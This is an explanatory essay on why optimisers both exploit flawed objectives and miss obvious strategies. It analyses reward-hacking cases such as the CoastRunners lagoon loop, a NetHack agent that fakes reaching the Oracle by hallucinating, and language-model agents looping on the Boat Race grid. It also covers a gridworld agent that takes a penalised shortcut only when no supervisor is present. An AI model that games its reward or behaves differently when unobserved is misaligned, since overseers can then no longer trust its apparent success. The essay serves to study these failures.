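# Why the same optimisers both game specifications and miss obvious alternative strategies

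## What optimisers do, and two ways they surprise people

An optimiser is any process that proposes strategies, scores them and shifts towards those that score higher. A strategy is a recognisable way of behaving, such as heading for the finish line or staying close to the entrance, and many sequences of actions may carry out the same one. Engineers use optimisers when they can tell a good result from a bad one but cannot write down the steps that lead to it, for example when they want a robot to walk. Researchers report two sorts of surprise. Optimisers find ways of scoring that the experts who built the task never thought of, often through some flaw in the task itself. They also fail to find strategies that a person would try in the first few minutes.

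The first kind of surprise is better documented. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases, from the work of more than 100 researchers, in which a system surprised the people running it. Such a collection shows that these surprises happen in many kinds of system, but it can't show how often, because researchers don't submit training runs that went as expected.

### The loop in three forms

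In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, sometimes at once and sometimes much later. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Training changes the agent's policy, which is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, recorded with its reward. If step t brings reward r(t) and the rollout lasts T steps, its total reward is R = r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T). The algorithm searches for the policy π with the highest expected total reward, J(π) = E[R], where the average is over the rollouts that π produces.

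Training from scratch starts with a policy that acts more or less at random. The algorithm runs a batch of rollouts, makes the actions in the better ones more probable and those in the worse ones less probable, then runs another batch with the updated policy. Because the policy generates the rollouts, it also determines what the algorithm learns from. An optimiser's proposal distribution is the set of probabilities with which it currently tries each strategy. If a strategy has almost no probability in that distribution, it is rarely tried, so the algorithm gets almost no evidence about how well it works.

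Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, while reinforcement learning usually keeps a single policy. The program scores each candidate with a fitness function, discards the weak ones, and makes new candidates by copying the survivors with random changes. The procedure doesn't require knowing why a candidate scored well. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment that Bird and Layzell published in 2002, which ran the search on a real circuit board of programmable switches. Bird and Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit that puts out a steady wave, at 25,000 cycles per second, and they left out the capacitors that engineers normally use to set the frequency. Their fitness function rewarded any output signal, closeness to the target frequency, and steadiness.

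The search produced a circuit with a near-perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency jumping about. The circuit was a radio receiver that used the board's copper tracks as an aerial and amplified signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Those signals held steady for only the 2 milliseconds over which the fitness function sampled them.

A language-model agent runs the loop in text. A language model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of human writing to predict text. Developers then commonly train it further, by reinforcement learning, on tasks such as mathematics and coding. To turn the model into an agent, a program describes the situation to it, lets it reason in writing, carries out the action it picks and shows it the result. *PRO-LONG* (2026) prints the prompt for one such agent, which plays the text-based dungeon game NetHack. The prompt consists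 of the current observation, a list of named actions with short descriptions, some tips, and a request for the next batch of actions. More elaborate agents write helper programs for the tedious parts of a task and keep notes in files.

Here the shifting can happen during training, when reward changes the network, or during a single attempt, when the network stays fixed and only its input text changes. In an attempt, an error message or a failed try makes a different next step more probable. The agent often gets no outside score at that stage and has only its own written judgement of whether it is making progress.

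### Scoring well without doing the job

In each of these forms, the optimiser works on a specified objective, meaning the reward or score it is given, which can differ from what the designer wants. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition of the result: behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Many researchers call this reward hacking.

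In one example, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego brick on top of a blue one. They rewarded the agent for the height of the red brick's bottom face, which is high when the brick sits on another brick. It is also high when the brick lies upside down, so the agent flipped the brick over, which is much easier than picking it up and stacking it.

Specification gaming exploits a flaw called a loophole. In the Lego task the loophole was in the reward, but Dharna and colleagues point out that it can equally be in the environment, even when the reward is sensible. They report an experiment in which researchers trained agents to win small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Rewards climbed, and the researchers took this for progress until they watched the battles. The agents had learned to run outside the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in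 computer player then took over their units and fought competently for them.

A solution can be surprising without being specification gaming. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, played a move that every trained player had learned to avoid, and it proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues put that move and the flipped brick on one spectrum of unexpected solutions, and they concede that they have no objective way of dividing it. A search guided only by score produces both kinds of solution, which differ in whether the score captured what the designer wanted.

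OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known case, a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the others. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, so the score does not directly measure progress round the course. The OpenAI team assumed that a high score would go together with finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games and trained a reinforcement-learning agent on the score.

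The agent could score well without finishing the course. It found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over, and it kept circling there in a large loop, timed to hit the targets just as they came back. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than anyone can by completing the course normally.

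Clark and Amodei give no raw scores and few details of the training, so the case is more an illustration than an experiment. It is still a good illustration because the mechanism is plain. A boat that drives the course leaves the targets behind as it goes, while a boat in the lagoon can collect from the same three for as long as the game lasts. Dharna and colleagues add that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the track had had no lagoon or a slightly different layout of targets. Someone looking for the loophole would therefore have needed the map as well as the reward function.

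Finishing the race in the ordinary way would have earned the boat less under the specified objective, so the boat did not miss a better strategy. The second kind of surprise happens only when an optimiser misses a strategy that would score well under its specified objective.

### Staying upstairs in NetHack

NetHack is a game from 1987 in which the player starts at the top of a randomly generated dungeon of about 50 levels, has to fetch an amulet from the bottom, and must then carry it back up and out, which players call ascending. Death is permanent, and each new game has a new dungeon. The score rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper. New players soon discover the stairs down, even if they understand little else, and the tips in the *PRO-LONG* prompt include looking for them.

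In 2021 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted a contest for programs that play NetHack. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports 483 registered entrants and 631 submissions, which included trained neural networks, hand-written programs and mixtures of the two. The organisers ranked entries by number of ascensions (wins), then by median in-game score, then by mean score. No entry came close to ascending, so in practice the median score decided the ranking.

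Many of the high-scoring agents camped on the early levels and killed whatever monsters turned up. Plots of the levels each finalist visited show that at least two of the neural entries stayed on the first level, apart from accidents such as falling through a hole. Hambro and colleagues concluded that many teams had raised their score "at the expense of progressing into the dungeon".

As in the lagoon, a score stood in for a goal and the agents pursued the score. But while the boat gained points by giving up the race, the NetHack agents gave up on descending the dungeon and scored far less than a player who masters it. The winning entry had a median score of 5,300, which the organisers place only just above beginner level. Human games that end in ascension average 6.98 million points, in a sample of 20,000 from a public server, and even the lowest score with which a player can ascend is 12,200.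 Descending looks like a missed alternative, meaning an available strategy that would have scored at least as well but that the optimiser did not adopt.

It is doubtful whether a better strategy was "available", as that definition requires. The 6.98 million is an average over games that people won, so it is a poor guide to what happens when a weak fighter takes the stairs. Such a character may die sooner, in which case camping was the best the agent could do. The contest rules also favoured camping, because entries had to play every type of character, including weak ones like the Tourist and the Healer, who are safer near the surface. One in 20 of the winning program's Valkyries, a strong type, scored above 30,000, but a few high scores like these don't raise a median.

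Camping was not safe either. A character that does not explore runs out of food, and Hambro and colleagues think this likely contributed to the very high number of deaths by starvation. Learning agents had also managed the first few staircases before. In *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), Heinrich Küttler and colleagues, who built the software the contest ran on, found that monk characters trained to collect gold learned to go deeper in search of more. They reached level 4.2 on average, and level 5.0 when they also received a bonus for novelty. Küttler and colleagues had already questioned whether the in-game score was enough to train an agent to solve the game. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) reports progress separately from the score because the two still do not always agree.

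Retellings of the contest tend to leave out another weakness in it as evidence, which is that people had written much of the behaviour by hand. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents learned to camp, but Hambro and colleagues describe some of the camping as intentional restriction. The overall winner used no neural network. The best entry in the neural category used a trained network for fighting and hand-written rules for exploring, so a programmer presumably decided to keep it on the first level. A team that rewrites its program after each look at the leaderboard is also an optimiser, and it is interesting that people under the same scoring settled on the same strategy. But the contest is weaker evidence about learning algorithms than it first appears. It shows more firmly that hand-written programs included explicit plans, such as finding a particular town, while the neural agents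 struggled to discover anything that resembled a plan.

A later NetHack agent is a cleaner example, because its behaviour came from training. In 2024 work recounted by Dharna and colleagues, Klissarov and colleagues set an agent the task of reaching the Oracle, a character found somewhere between levels 4 and 9. Earlier methods had often failed, but this agent succeeded in 40 per cent of its attempts. It stayed on the first level and hunted for a monster called the yellow mold. Killing and eating one makes the character hallucinate and see every monster change at random into other creatures. Eventually a monster next to the agent would look like the Oracle, and the software, which checked only for the Oracle's image on an adjacent square, recorded a success. We don't know whether going down to find the real Oracle would have succeeded more often, so this may not count as a missed alternative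 in the strict sense. Still, the agent had worked out an obscure chain of events that no previous algorithm in that environment had found.

Programs can win NetHack. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra ascended on a public server in September 2026, on its third attempt. He believes this is the first recorded ascension by a language-model agent. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, claim that their company Antithesis's search software can now find a winning path within five minutes in nearly 80 per cent of the game's random dungeons. If a way down and back existed all along, how can a process inventive enough to find the lagoon and the yellow mold fail to find the stairs?

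## Whether finding loopholes and missing easy strategies really conflict

An agent that can work out how to hunt a yellow mold ought to be able to walk down a flight of stairs. The reasoning behind that expectation has four steps:

1. Finding a loophole that experts missed takes great search ability.
2. Search ability is general, so an optimiser that finds hard strategies will also find easy ones.
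3. The missed alternative was easier than the loophole.
4. Therefore the optimiser should have found the missed alternative.

The argument also rests on the unstated assumption that the alternative would have scored at least as well as the loophole under the specified objective. In some famous cases the alternative would have scored worse, so the optimiser's failure to use it is not puzzling, however good the optimiser is at searching.

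### How much skill a loophole takes

Go provides the best support for the first premise. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver of DeepMind on AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself. Over 40 days of training, it found the corner openings that human players had refined over thousands of years, then replaced some of them with its own, which players now study. Silver attributes this to millions of small discoveries building on one another. AlphaGo Zero's designers wanted it to win at Go, so it wasn't exploiting a loophole. But a search that can improve on thousands of years of human play could presumably also find a flaw that a few engineers overlooked.

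On the other hand, experts may overlook a loophole because they never considered that kind of behaviour, and then finding it may take almost no skill. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a miniature boat race on a board of 5 by 5 cells. The designers want the agent to sail clockwise round a square track. It earns 3 points each time it enters a cell marked with an arrow while moving in the arrow's direction, so it can also score by repeatedly stepping back off the arrow and on again. Both of the learning algorithms tested learned to do this. An agent that starts beside an arrow and moves at random in four directions has a 1 in 16 chance of stepping onto it and straight back in its first two moves.

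*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses the same board with a small network of 15,749 parameters, and likewise reports that an agent trained on this reward discovers the exploit by itself. Leike and colleagues put the loophole there on purpose, so no expert missed it. The board is evidence that a loophole can be very easy to find, but we can't infer from it how easy the typical one is to find.

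Even a solution that looks like the product of skilled search may take little skill to find. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for extra rewards that would help an agent learn to fetch keys and open doors. One search used CMA-ES, a method that keeps shifting its sampling towards the candidates that did best. The other drew 120 candidates blindly from the same range. In fresh training runs, the best blind draw had an average success rate of 0.632, against 0.596 for the CMA-ES winner, although the CMA-ES winner did better on a task that neither search had used. Metoyer suggests, though nobody has tested this, that only four yes-or-no features mattered much, in which case about one blind draw in 16 would get all four right.

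So the first premise holds for some discoveries but not others. The experts' surprise is a poor guide to which ones, because it depends on what they expected as well as how hard the search was.

### Whether search ability carries over

AlphaGo Zero also supports the second premise, because it found the standard openings before the new ones. If every search moved from familiar strategies to strange ones in this way, an optimiser that had found a strange strategy would already have tried the familiar ones.

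But what an optimiser can find also depends on how it chooses its actions. In one of the games that Leike and colleagues built, the agent chooses between two boxes, and an opponent puts the reward in whichever box it predicts the agent is less likely to choose. The sensible strategy is to choose at random. One algorithm, A2C, learns a probability for each action, so it could learn to randomise, and it solved the game almost perfectly. The other, Rainbow, takes the action it values most, except for a share of random moves it makes to explore. It learned to push against a wall until a random move carried it left or right. This worked reasonably well at first but became a poor strategy as the training schedule cut the random moves to 1 in 100.

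Rainbow needed its ingenious trick because it could not simply randomise, even though most people would find randomising easier to think of than the trick.

It is plausible that a better search will on average find more strategies of every kind, which is a weak version of the second premise. But the argument depends on a much stronger version, in which an optimiser that finds one strategy must also find every easier one. The two-box game is a counterexample to the stronger version, at least if "easier" means easier for a person.

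The third premise has the same weakness, since people usually judge what is easy by what they would find easy themselves. Researchers could defend it without comparing the learner to people by training the same learner on the same task with the loophole removed. If it then finds the alternative, that strategy was within its abilities, and we can fairly ask why the learner missed it when the loophole was there.

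### Loopholes that beat, tie with or lose to the intended solution

Even if all three premises were true, we would still have to check the unstated assumption about scores by comparing the loophole with the intended solution under the specified objective. This comparison has three possible outcomes.

The loophole may score higher, as the lagoon in CoastRunners did, and then the agent has missed nothing. Another board in *AI Safety Gridworlds* works the same way. The agent can take a shortcut across a tile that loses it 30 points only when a supervisor is present. The designers want it to take the long way round whether or not the supervisor is there, but the shortcut scores higher when the supervisor is absent, and both algorithms took it then. A more powerful search would only have found these loopholes sooner, so the designers would have to change the objective.

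A loophole may also score exactly the same as the intended solution, as it does in the Boat Race grid. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) shows the board, which has eight track cells around a central wall. The four corner cells are plain, and the four cells between them have arrows. Entering an arrow cell in the right direction earns 3 points, and every step deducts 1.

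| Strategy | Steps | Points from arrows | Cost of steps | Net reward | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full lap | 8 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 8 | +4 | 0.5 |
| Onto one arrow and back | 2 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 2 | +1 | 0.5 |

Starting from a corner, the two strategies produce the same rewards in the same order: +2, −1, +2, −1 and so on. Even an algorithm that values early rewards more than late ones therefore has no reason to prefer either. No other strategy can do better, because arrow cells and plain cells alternate, so the agent can enter an arrow at most every second step. The highest possible total reward is half the number of steps, or 50 points in the 100-step episodes that Leike and colleagues used.

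This clears up a confusing set of numbers in a recent replication, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), in which language models played the same board. One model sailed almost perfect laps and averaged 24.07 points, while models that had learned the back-and-forth loop in training scored about 22. A table in the paper gives the maximum as roughly 50, which would mean that both strategies fall far short of the best possible score.

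But Çağatan and Zhao inferred that maximum from the 2017 work, and they stopped their own episodes at 50 steps. The actual maximum is 25, so both strategies come close to it. An agent that enters k arrows in 50 steps earns 3k − 50 points, which is 25 for k = 25 and 22 for k = 24. The models in the loop therefore missed about one arrow per episode, and the small gap between 22 and 24.07 comes from how accurately the models carried out their strategies rather than which strategy they chose.

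Çağatan and Zhao describe completing laps as globally optimal. That is true by the hidden measure of progress that the designers care about, but laps and the loop are equally good under the reward that the models trained on. Full laps still count as a missed alternative, because they would have scored at least as well. But an agent that ignores them loses no reward, and it would have no reason to switch if it optimised harder. Since the reward doesn't favour either strategy, it also can't explain why so many agents end up in the loop rather than completing laps.

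A small change to the rule would break the tie. If stepping backwards off an arrow took away the 3 points earned from it, the loop would lose 1 point per step and laps would still gain half a point.

### When the loophole loses

An optimiser may also end up with a loophole that scores worse than the intended solution. It has plainly failed to optimise only in this case. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) reports the clearest experiments of this kind. In the game DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It gets up to 1 point for reaching the goal, and less the longer it takes.

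A beginner rarely earns that reward, so Metoyer added another, modelled on hunger. The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5, grows over time in most of the experiments and falls when the agent satisfies it. If the needs are h₁, h₂ and h₃, the agent's total discomfort is D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃², which starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The added reward at each step is the amount by which D has fallen, which is negative if D has risen.

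Over a whole attempt, these gains and losses add up to D at the start minus D at the end. D can't go below zero, so the agent can never earn more than 0.75 in total from its needs.

Metoyer then gave the agent a free action that resets all three needs to zero. An agent that never reaches the goal still earns at most 0.75, however often it uses the reset. An agent that uses it once or twice and also solves the task can earn at least 1.462 on each of 200 sampled layouts. The best strategy therefore uses the reset and still goes to the goal.

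The agents learned with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. They solved DoorKey in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second game, in which the agent has to fetch a ball from behind a locked door, adding the reset action reduced the number of solved runs from 20 out of 20 to none. The DoorKey agents with the reset action ended up with about 0.7 points, less than half of what was available. But they had reached the goal at least once in 79 of the 80 runs, typically within the first 27,000 or so of 2 million training steps.

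These experiments also pass the test for the third premise, since the same learner usually solved the task without the reset. Metoyer calculated the 1.462 figure only after the experiments, and for an agent that sees the whole board. The real agents saw a 7-by-7-cell window, but this can't be the main obstacle, because the agents without the reset solved the game with the same window.

It is safer to say that the agents failed to learn the task than that they became addicted to the reset, a reading Metoyer advises against. Their policies stayed close to random, and in two of the four DoorKey settings they pressed the reset less often than an agent choosing at random would. Metoyer suggests that a nearly random agent already presses often enough to collect most of the 0.75, and that these frequent small rewards then drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. The experiments did not test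 this explanation.

A small penalty for pressing the reset was enough to get the agents to solve DoorKey again. They solved it in 3 of 20 runs when each press lost them 0.01 points, and in all 20 when it lost them 0.1 points. Metoyer had predicted that they would still mostly fail at the higher penalty.

The result also held for a different reward. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer publicly registered a prediction that learning would collapse, then added the same free reset to the reward that CMA-ES had found. The average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of runs that solved the task fell from 20 out of 20 to 4. Agents with no added reward averaged 0.286 in a separate set of runs, so they did better than agents with an added reward they could satisfy for themselves.

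In some of the earlier experiments, which had no reset action, the agents found a more recognisable exploit. When the needs grew quickly, the agents in nine of ten runs repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, because each pick-up brought an immediate reward by relieving one need. The other two needs stayed near their maximum. With later rewards counted slightly less, these agents averaged −0.936 points, while a route that solved the task was worth at least 0.966 on every layout.

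Metoyer tested whether the agents fell into this habit because they had not yet discovered the goal. In runs where needs grew more slowly, agents started in the goal room early in training. The habit still took hold in 10 of 20 runs, compared with 9 of 20 without the head start.

An agent can choose a lower-scoring option even when the objective has no flaw. On one of the boards that Leike and colleagues built, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a gold coin and can pick up 5 more by drinking a flask of whisky on the way. After drinking, it moves at random 90 per cent of the time, and it loses a point for each wasted step. Rainbow drank the whisky and scored lower. With a different update rule that learned from the actions it actually took, it avoided the flask. Çağatan and Zhao report something similar in language models that they trained to cross an island. The smaller models learned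 to walk into the water, which ended the attempt early and avoided further step penalties, although reaching the goal would have earned 50 points.

### What people report

Published stories may make the conflict look sharper than it is. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collected first-hand accounts from researchers in evolutionary search, and Dharna and colleagues present their own collection as its sequel. Researchers recounted 16 of the sequel's 26 cases for the first time, and it mostly leaves out staged tests of whether a model will misbehave. Dharna and colleagues conclude that unexpected behaviour is common in modern AI.

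The collected cases can't show how often optimisers find the loopholes available to them, though. To work that out, we would need to include the uneventful training runs and know how many of them contained a loophole. Nobody knows this for ordinary tasks, because a loophole that neither the designers nor the optimiser noticed goes unrecorded.

Selective reporting alone can create the appearance of a paradox. Suppose an optimiser finds 90 per cent of easy strategies and 5 per cent of hard ones, which are invented figures but roughly what the weak version of the second premise predicts. Given 1,000 of each, it will find 50 hard strategies and miss 100 easy ones. People will find those 150 results surprising enough to write up, but not the 900 easy finds and 950 hard misses. Someone who read only the write-ups would conclude that the optimiser was much better at hard problems than at easy ones.

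Experiments with a known loophole do better, because the experimenter can count the runs that failed to use it. But the count still depends on which runs the experimenter reports. Leike and colleagues trained each algorithm 20 times on each board and, as they disclosed, left the worst-performing quarter of the runs out of their averages because A2C was unstable.

Metoyer lists the outcome of all 94 predictions registered for *Satisfied, Not Solving*, including the 32 that missed. How often agents settled into dropping and re-grabbing the key varied widely with the details. In DoorKey, the habit took hold in 27 of 60 runs when the algorithm used a routine step that rescales the learning signal within each batch, and in none of 60 when it did not. In a fresh set of runs, it took hold in 9 of 20 with the step and in none without it. In the second game, re-grabbing the key also relieved a need,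 and agents did it repeatedly early in training, but none of 80 runs settled on it.

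## What makes a strategy obvious, and to whom

On the Boat Race board, sailing laps and stepping back and forth over one arrow earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't explain why so many agents settle on stepping back and forth. At least part of the reason is that stepping back and forth takes fewer correct moves. Suppose an agent picks one of the four moves at random for each cell of the track and always makes that move there. To step back and forth over the first arrow, it needs the right move in two cells, which has a probability of 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 16. To sail laps, it needs the right move in all eight cells, which has a probability of 1 in 65,536. Real learning algorithms don't choose policies this way, but they do start from roughly random behaviour, and from there they need to learn fewer correct moves to step back and forth than to sail laps.

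A person looking at the same board would probably think of the lap first, because the cells look like a racetrack. So whether a strategy is obvious depends on the agent. From here on, a strategy is obvious to an agent when that agent's proposal distribution gives it a high probability.

Let q be the probability that an optimiser tries a given strategy in one rollout. If q stays the same across rollouts, the optimiser needs 1/q rollouts on average to try the strategy for the first time. Its chance of trying the strategy at least once in N rollouts is 1 − (1 − q)^N. This is about 63 per cent when N is 1/q, and over 99 per cent when N is 5/q.

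*Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) proves a version of this result for programs that draw sequences of actions from a fixed policy until one sequence reaches a goal. If each attempt lasts at most d steps, and the sequences that reach the goal within d steps have a total probability of q, the program needs at most d/q steps on average. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of induction, had earlier divided the time it takes to test a solution by the solution's probability, and called the result the conceptual jump size. *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*, by Grace Solomonoff, describes it as a measure for search.

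If the optimiser stays as it is now, the expected wait before it first tries the strategy is 1/q. Learning changes q, so this estimate can be far too high or too low for a whole training run.

### Counting button presses

Suppose an agent has four buttons (up, down, left and right) and presses them at random. The probability of producing one exact sequence of 10 presses is 1/4¹⁰, or about 1 in a million. At one attempt per second, the agent would take 12 days on average to produce it. For one exact sequence of 60 presses, the probability is 1/4⁶⁰, or about 7.5 × 10⁻³⁷. A computer making a billion attempts per second would need about 4 × 10¹⁹ years on average, roughly 3 billion times the age of the universe.

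Few strategies depend on one exact sequence of presses, so random search has a better chance of finding one that takes 60 presses than these figures suggest. Suppose the agent is in an open room, and a staircase is five squares to the right and five squares up. The agent can make those ten moves in any order, so 252 different sequences reach the staircase in ten presses, and the probability of getting there rises from 1 in a million to about 1 in 4,200.

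A looser strategy gains far more. Suppose the agent only has to get ten squares to the right of where it started at some point during 60 presses, wherever else it wanders. About 9 × 10³⁴ of the possible sequences do this, or about 7 per cent. If the agent instead had to cross a narrow bridge on which any wrong press was fatal, only one exact sequence would work. How obvious a strategy is to a random agent therefore depends heavily on how forgiving the environment is.

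This may be why the robot arm flipped its Lego brick. Many clumsy pushes could plausibly turn a brick over, while stacking requires a grip, a lift and a release in the right order and the right place. Orseau and colleagues choose between search methods on similar grounds. Sampling from a policy works well when many paths lead to the goal, even if each is improbable. When only one path does, searching the sequences systematically works better.

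*Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent trained to play Pokémon Red, a 1996 Game Boy game in which the player explores a large map, catches creatures and trains them for battles. Most versions of the agent reached Cerulean City, the site of the second major contest, in between 53 and 93 per cent of attempts. Pleines and colleagues report that skilled human players need about 16,000 steps to get there. The agent had seven buttons, so the probability of pressing one exact sequence of that length at random is about 10⁻¹³⁵²². The agent could still reach the city because a vast number of sequences lead there, and because it earned small rewards along the way that made the next stage more probable. When Pleines and colleagues removed the reward for visiting new places, the agent reached none of the milestones.

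### The designer's distribution and the optimiser's

Designers have proposal distributions too. Let p be the probability that a designer thinks of a given strategy when trying to imagine one way the optimiser might score. A loophole surprises designers when its p is low and its q is high. An obvious strategy that the optimiser overlooks has a high p and a low q. When both are high, the optimiser does what designers expected, so people rarely report it.

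If we sort all behaviour into strategies that don't overlap, p and q each add up to 1 across the list. The optimiser can therefore give some strategies more probability than the designer does only by giving others less, and the total excess equals the total shortfall. Any two distributions that differ enough will produce both kinds of surprise, provided that some strategies in each group score well. Without that condition, all of the optimiser's extra probability could go to strategies that score badly, such as walking into walls.

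A strategy that is easy to find under one of the two distributions can be hard to find under the other, so an optimiser clever enough to find the loophole can still miss the easy strategy. The argument that it should have found both depends on ranking all strategies on a single scale of difficulty.

The number of tries also matters. If a designer considers 100 possibilities and the optimiser runs a million rollouts, the designer will probably think of most strategies with p above 1 in 100, and the optimiser will probably try most strategies with q above 1 in a million. Even if the two distributions were identical, the optimiser would find many loopholes that the designer had not considered. But it would almost never fail to try a strategy that the designer thought of at once, because q would have to be at least about 10,000 times lower than p. An untried easy strategy is therefore better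 evidence that the two distributions differ than a surprising loophole is.

A simulated humanoid found a gait with a low p and a high q. Researchers who train these robots to walk usually end the attempt when the torso drops below a set height. Dharna and colleagues print an account by Batra and colleagues, who removed this rule and had their algorithm look for as many different gaits as possible, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. Batra's team assumed that no gait could keep both feet off the ground. The robot immediately fell over and slid along by moving its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost never touching the ground. An untrained humanoid falls over anyway, so gaits that begin with a fall are easy for it to try. The height rule had kept q at or near zero for all such gaits.

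Expertise can also lower p for strategies that work. In poker, weak players sometimes bet everything for no good reason, so professionals associated very large bets with bad play. Libratus, a program that beat top professionals in 2017, sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. Noam Brown, who led the team that built it, told an interviewer that the professionals said such bets were one of the main things they would do more of afterwards.

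### What people bring to a new game

We can see how much people's proposal distributions depend on prior knowledge by taking some of that knowledge away. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a browser game with platforms, ladders, spikes, a hostile pink creature, a key and a door. The player has to fetch the key and then reach the door. Touching the creature or the spikes, or falling off the lowest platform, sends the player back to the start.

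They then made versions that looked different but had the same layout, rewards and shortest route. For each version, they recruited a separate group of 120 people online. They told the players to use the arrow keys to finish as quickly as possible, but didn't tell them what the goal was.

| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths | Different positions visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
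| Ladders that need a zigzag of key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Plain blocks in place of objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space with the same textures as platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for the creature and fire for the ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| As the version above with confusing textures, but every platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
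| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All the visual clues about objects removed | 20 | 40 | about 9 times the original |

Turning the screen on its side, so that gravity pulled sideways, raised the average time to about 3 minutes, and so did reversing the arrow keys. With all the visual clues gone, the players' paths looked almost random, and many people gave up even though Dubey and colleagues raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average may therefore understate how hard that version was. Dubey and colleagues also made a version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, which they found extremely hard to finish even though they had played earlier versions hundreds of times.

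Misleading pictures slowed people down more than plain blocks did. Someone who sees a ladder drawn as fire is less likely to touch it because of what they know about fire. Prior knowledge makes some strategies more likely by making others less likely, so it can leave a person worse off than if they had no clue at all.

The theoretical paper *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) connects the benefit of past experience to how much information that experience shares with the new problem. Game designers use keys, doors and ladders because players already know what these are for. A player's past experience therefore shares a lot of information with the solution, and so, to some extent, does what a language model has learned from human writing.

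An agent trained from scratch has none of this prior knowledge. In a smaller game with a robot and a princess, 40 people took about 3,000 key presses to finish, and another 40 took about 6,500 in a version whose pictures gave no clues. A reinforcement-learning agent needed about 4 million for either version. The experiment used an agent that earned extra reward for reaching situations it could not yet predict, because the standard algorithm A3C had come nowhere near solving the game after 10 million steps.

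Dubey and colleagues also tested the agent on versions of the small game with different clues missing. It did about as well without recognisable objects, with decoys, and with empty space that looked solid. But it needed nearly twice as many steps when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, which Dubey and colleagues think is because its convolutional network processes similar patches of an image in a similar way. Even an agent that learns from scratch is biased by the design of its network, in this case towards treating similar-looking things alike, as people do.

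The comparison is limited because the agent's figures are averages over five successful training runs, so they don't show how often it failed. The people also already knew that games have goals and that moving up or right often counts as progress, so "obvious to a person" here means obvious to someone who has seen video games before.

Prior knowledge can also make people miss something that random behaviour finds. In another simple game, Dubey and colleagues hid rewards in the empty space around a robot and a princess. The 30 human players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. Presumably nobody had told the players about the hidden rewards, so their choice wasn't foolish. But they were unlikely to explore the empty space and the random agent was likely to, which is the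 reverse of what happened with the key and the door.

### The agent that stayed with the flowers

Two situations can also count as the same to a person but not under a reward function, or the reverse. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Peter Whidden, who trained an agent to play Pokémon Red. To encourage exploration, his program stored small copies of the screens the agent had seen. At each step it compared the current screen with the stored ones, and if none was close enough, it rewarded the agent and stored the new screen.

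This got the agent out of its starting room, but it then stayed in one part of the first town. The animated flowers, water and walking characters there kept combining into screens that the program had not stored, so the agent could earn a steady reward without going anywhere. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after the idea of a curious agent that gets stuck watching a screen of random static.

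Few people would think of standing near flowers as a way to explore, so p was very low. The agent could do it with any sequence of button presses that kept it in that part of town, so q was high. Travelling to the next town required a much more specific sequence.

Whidden fixed the problem by raising the threshold for how different a screen had to be to earn a reward. The flowers no longer counted as new, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. He changed only which differences between screens counted towards the reward, and kept the same game and the aim of rewarding exploration.

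Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent observing only the presence of flowers, not their exact shape and colour, would also avoid this trap, though it might then find another source of endless novelty at that level of description. Pleines and colleagues, in later work with Whidden, rewarded the agent with 0.005 points for each new map coordinate it reached, and gave it an extra image marking the coordinates it had already visited. An agent standing beside the flowers stays at the same coordinates, so this small reframing removes the trap.

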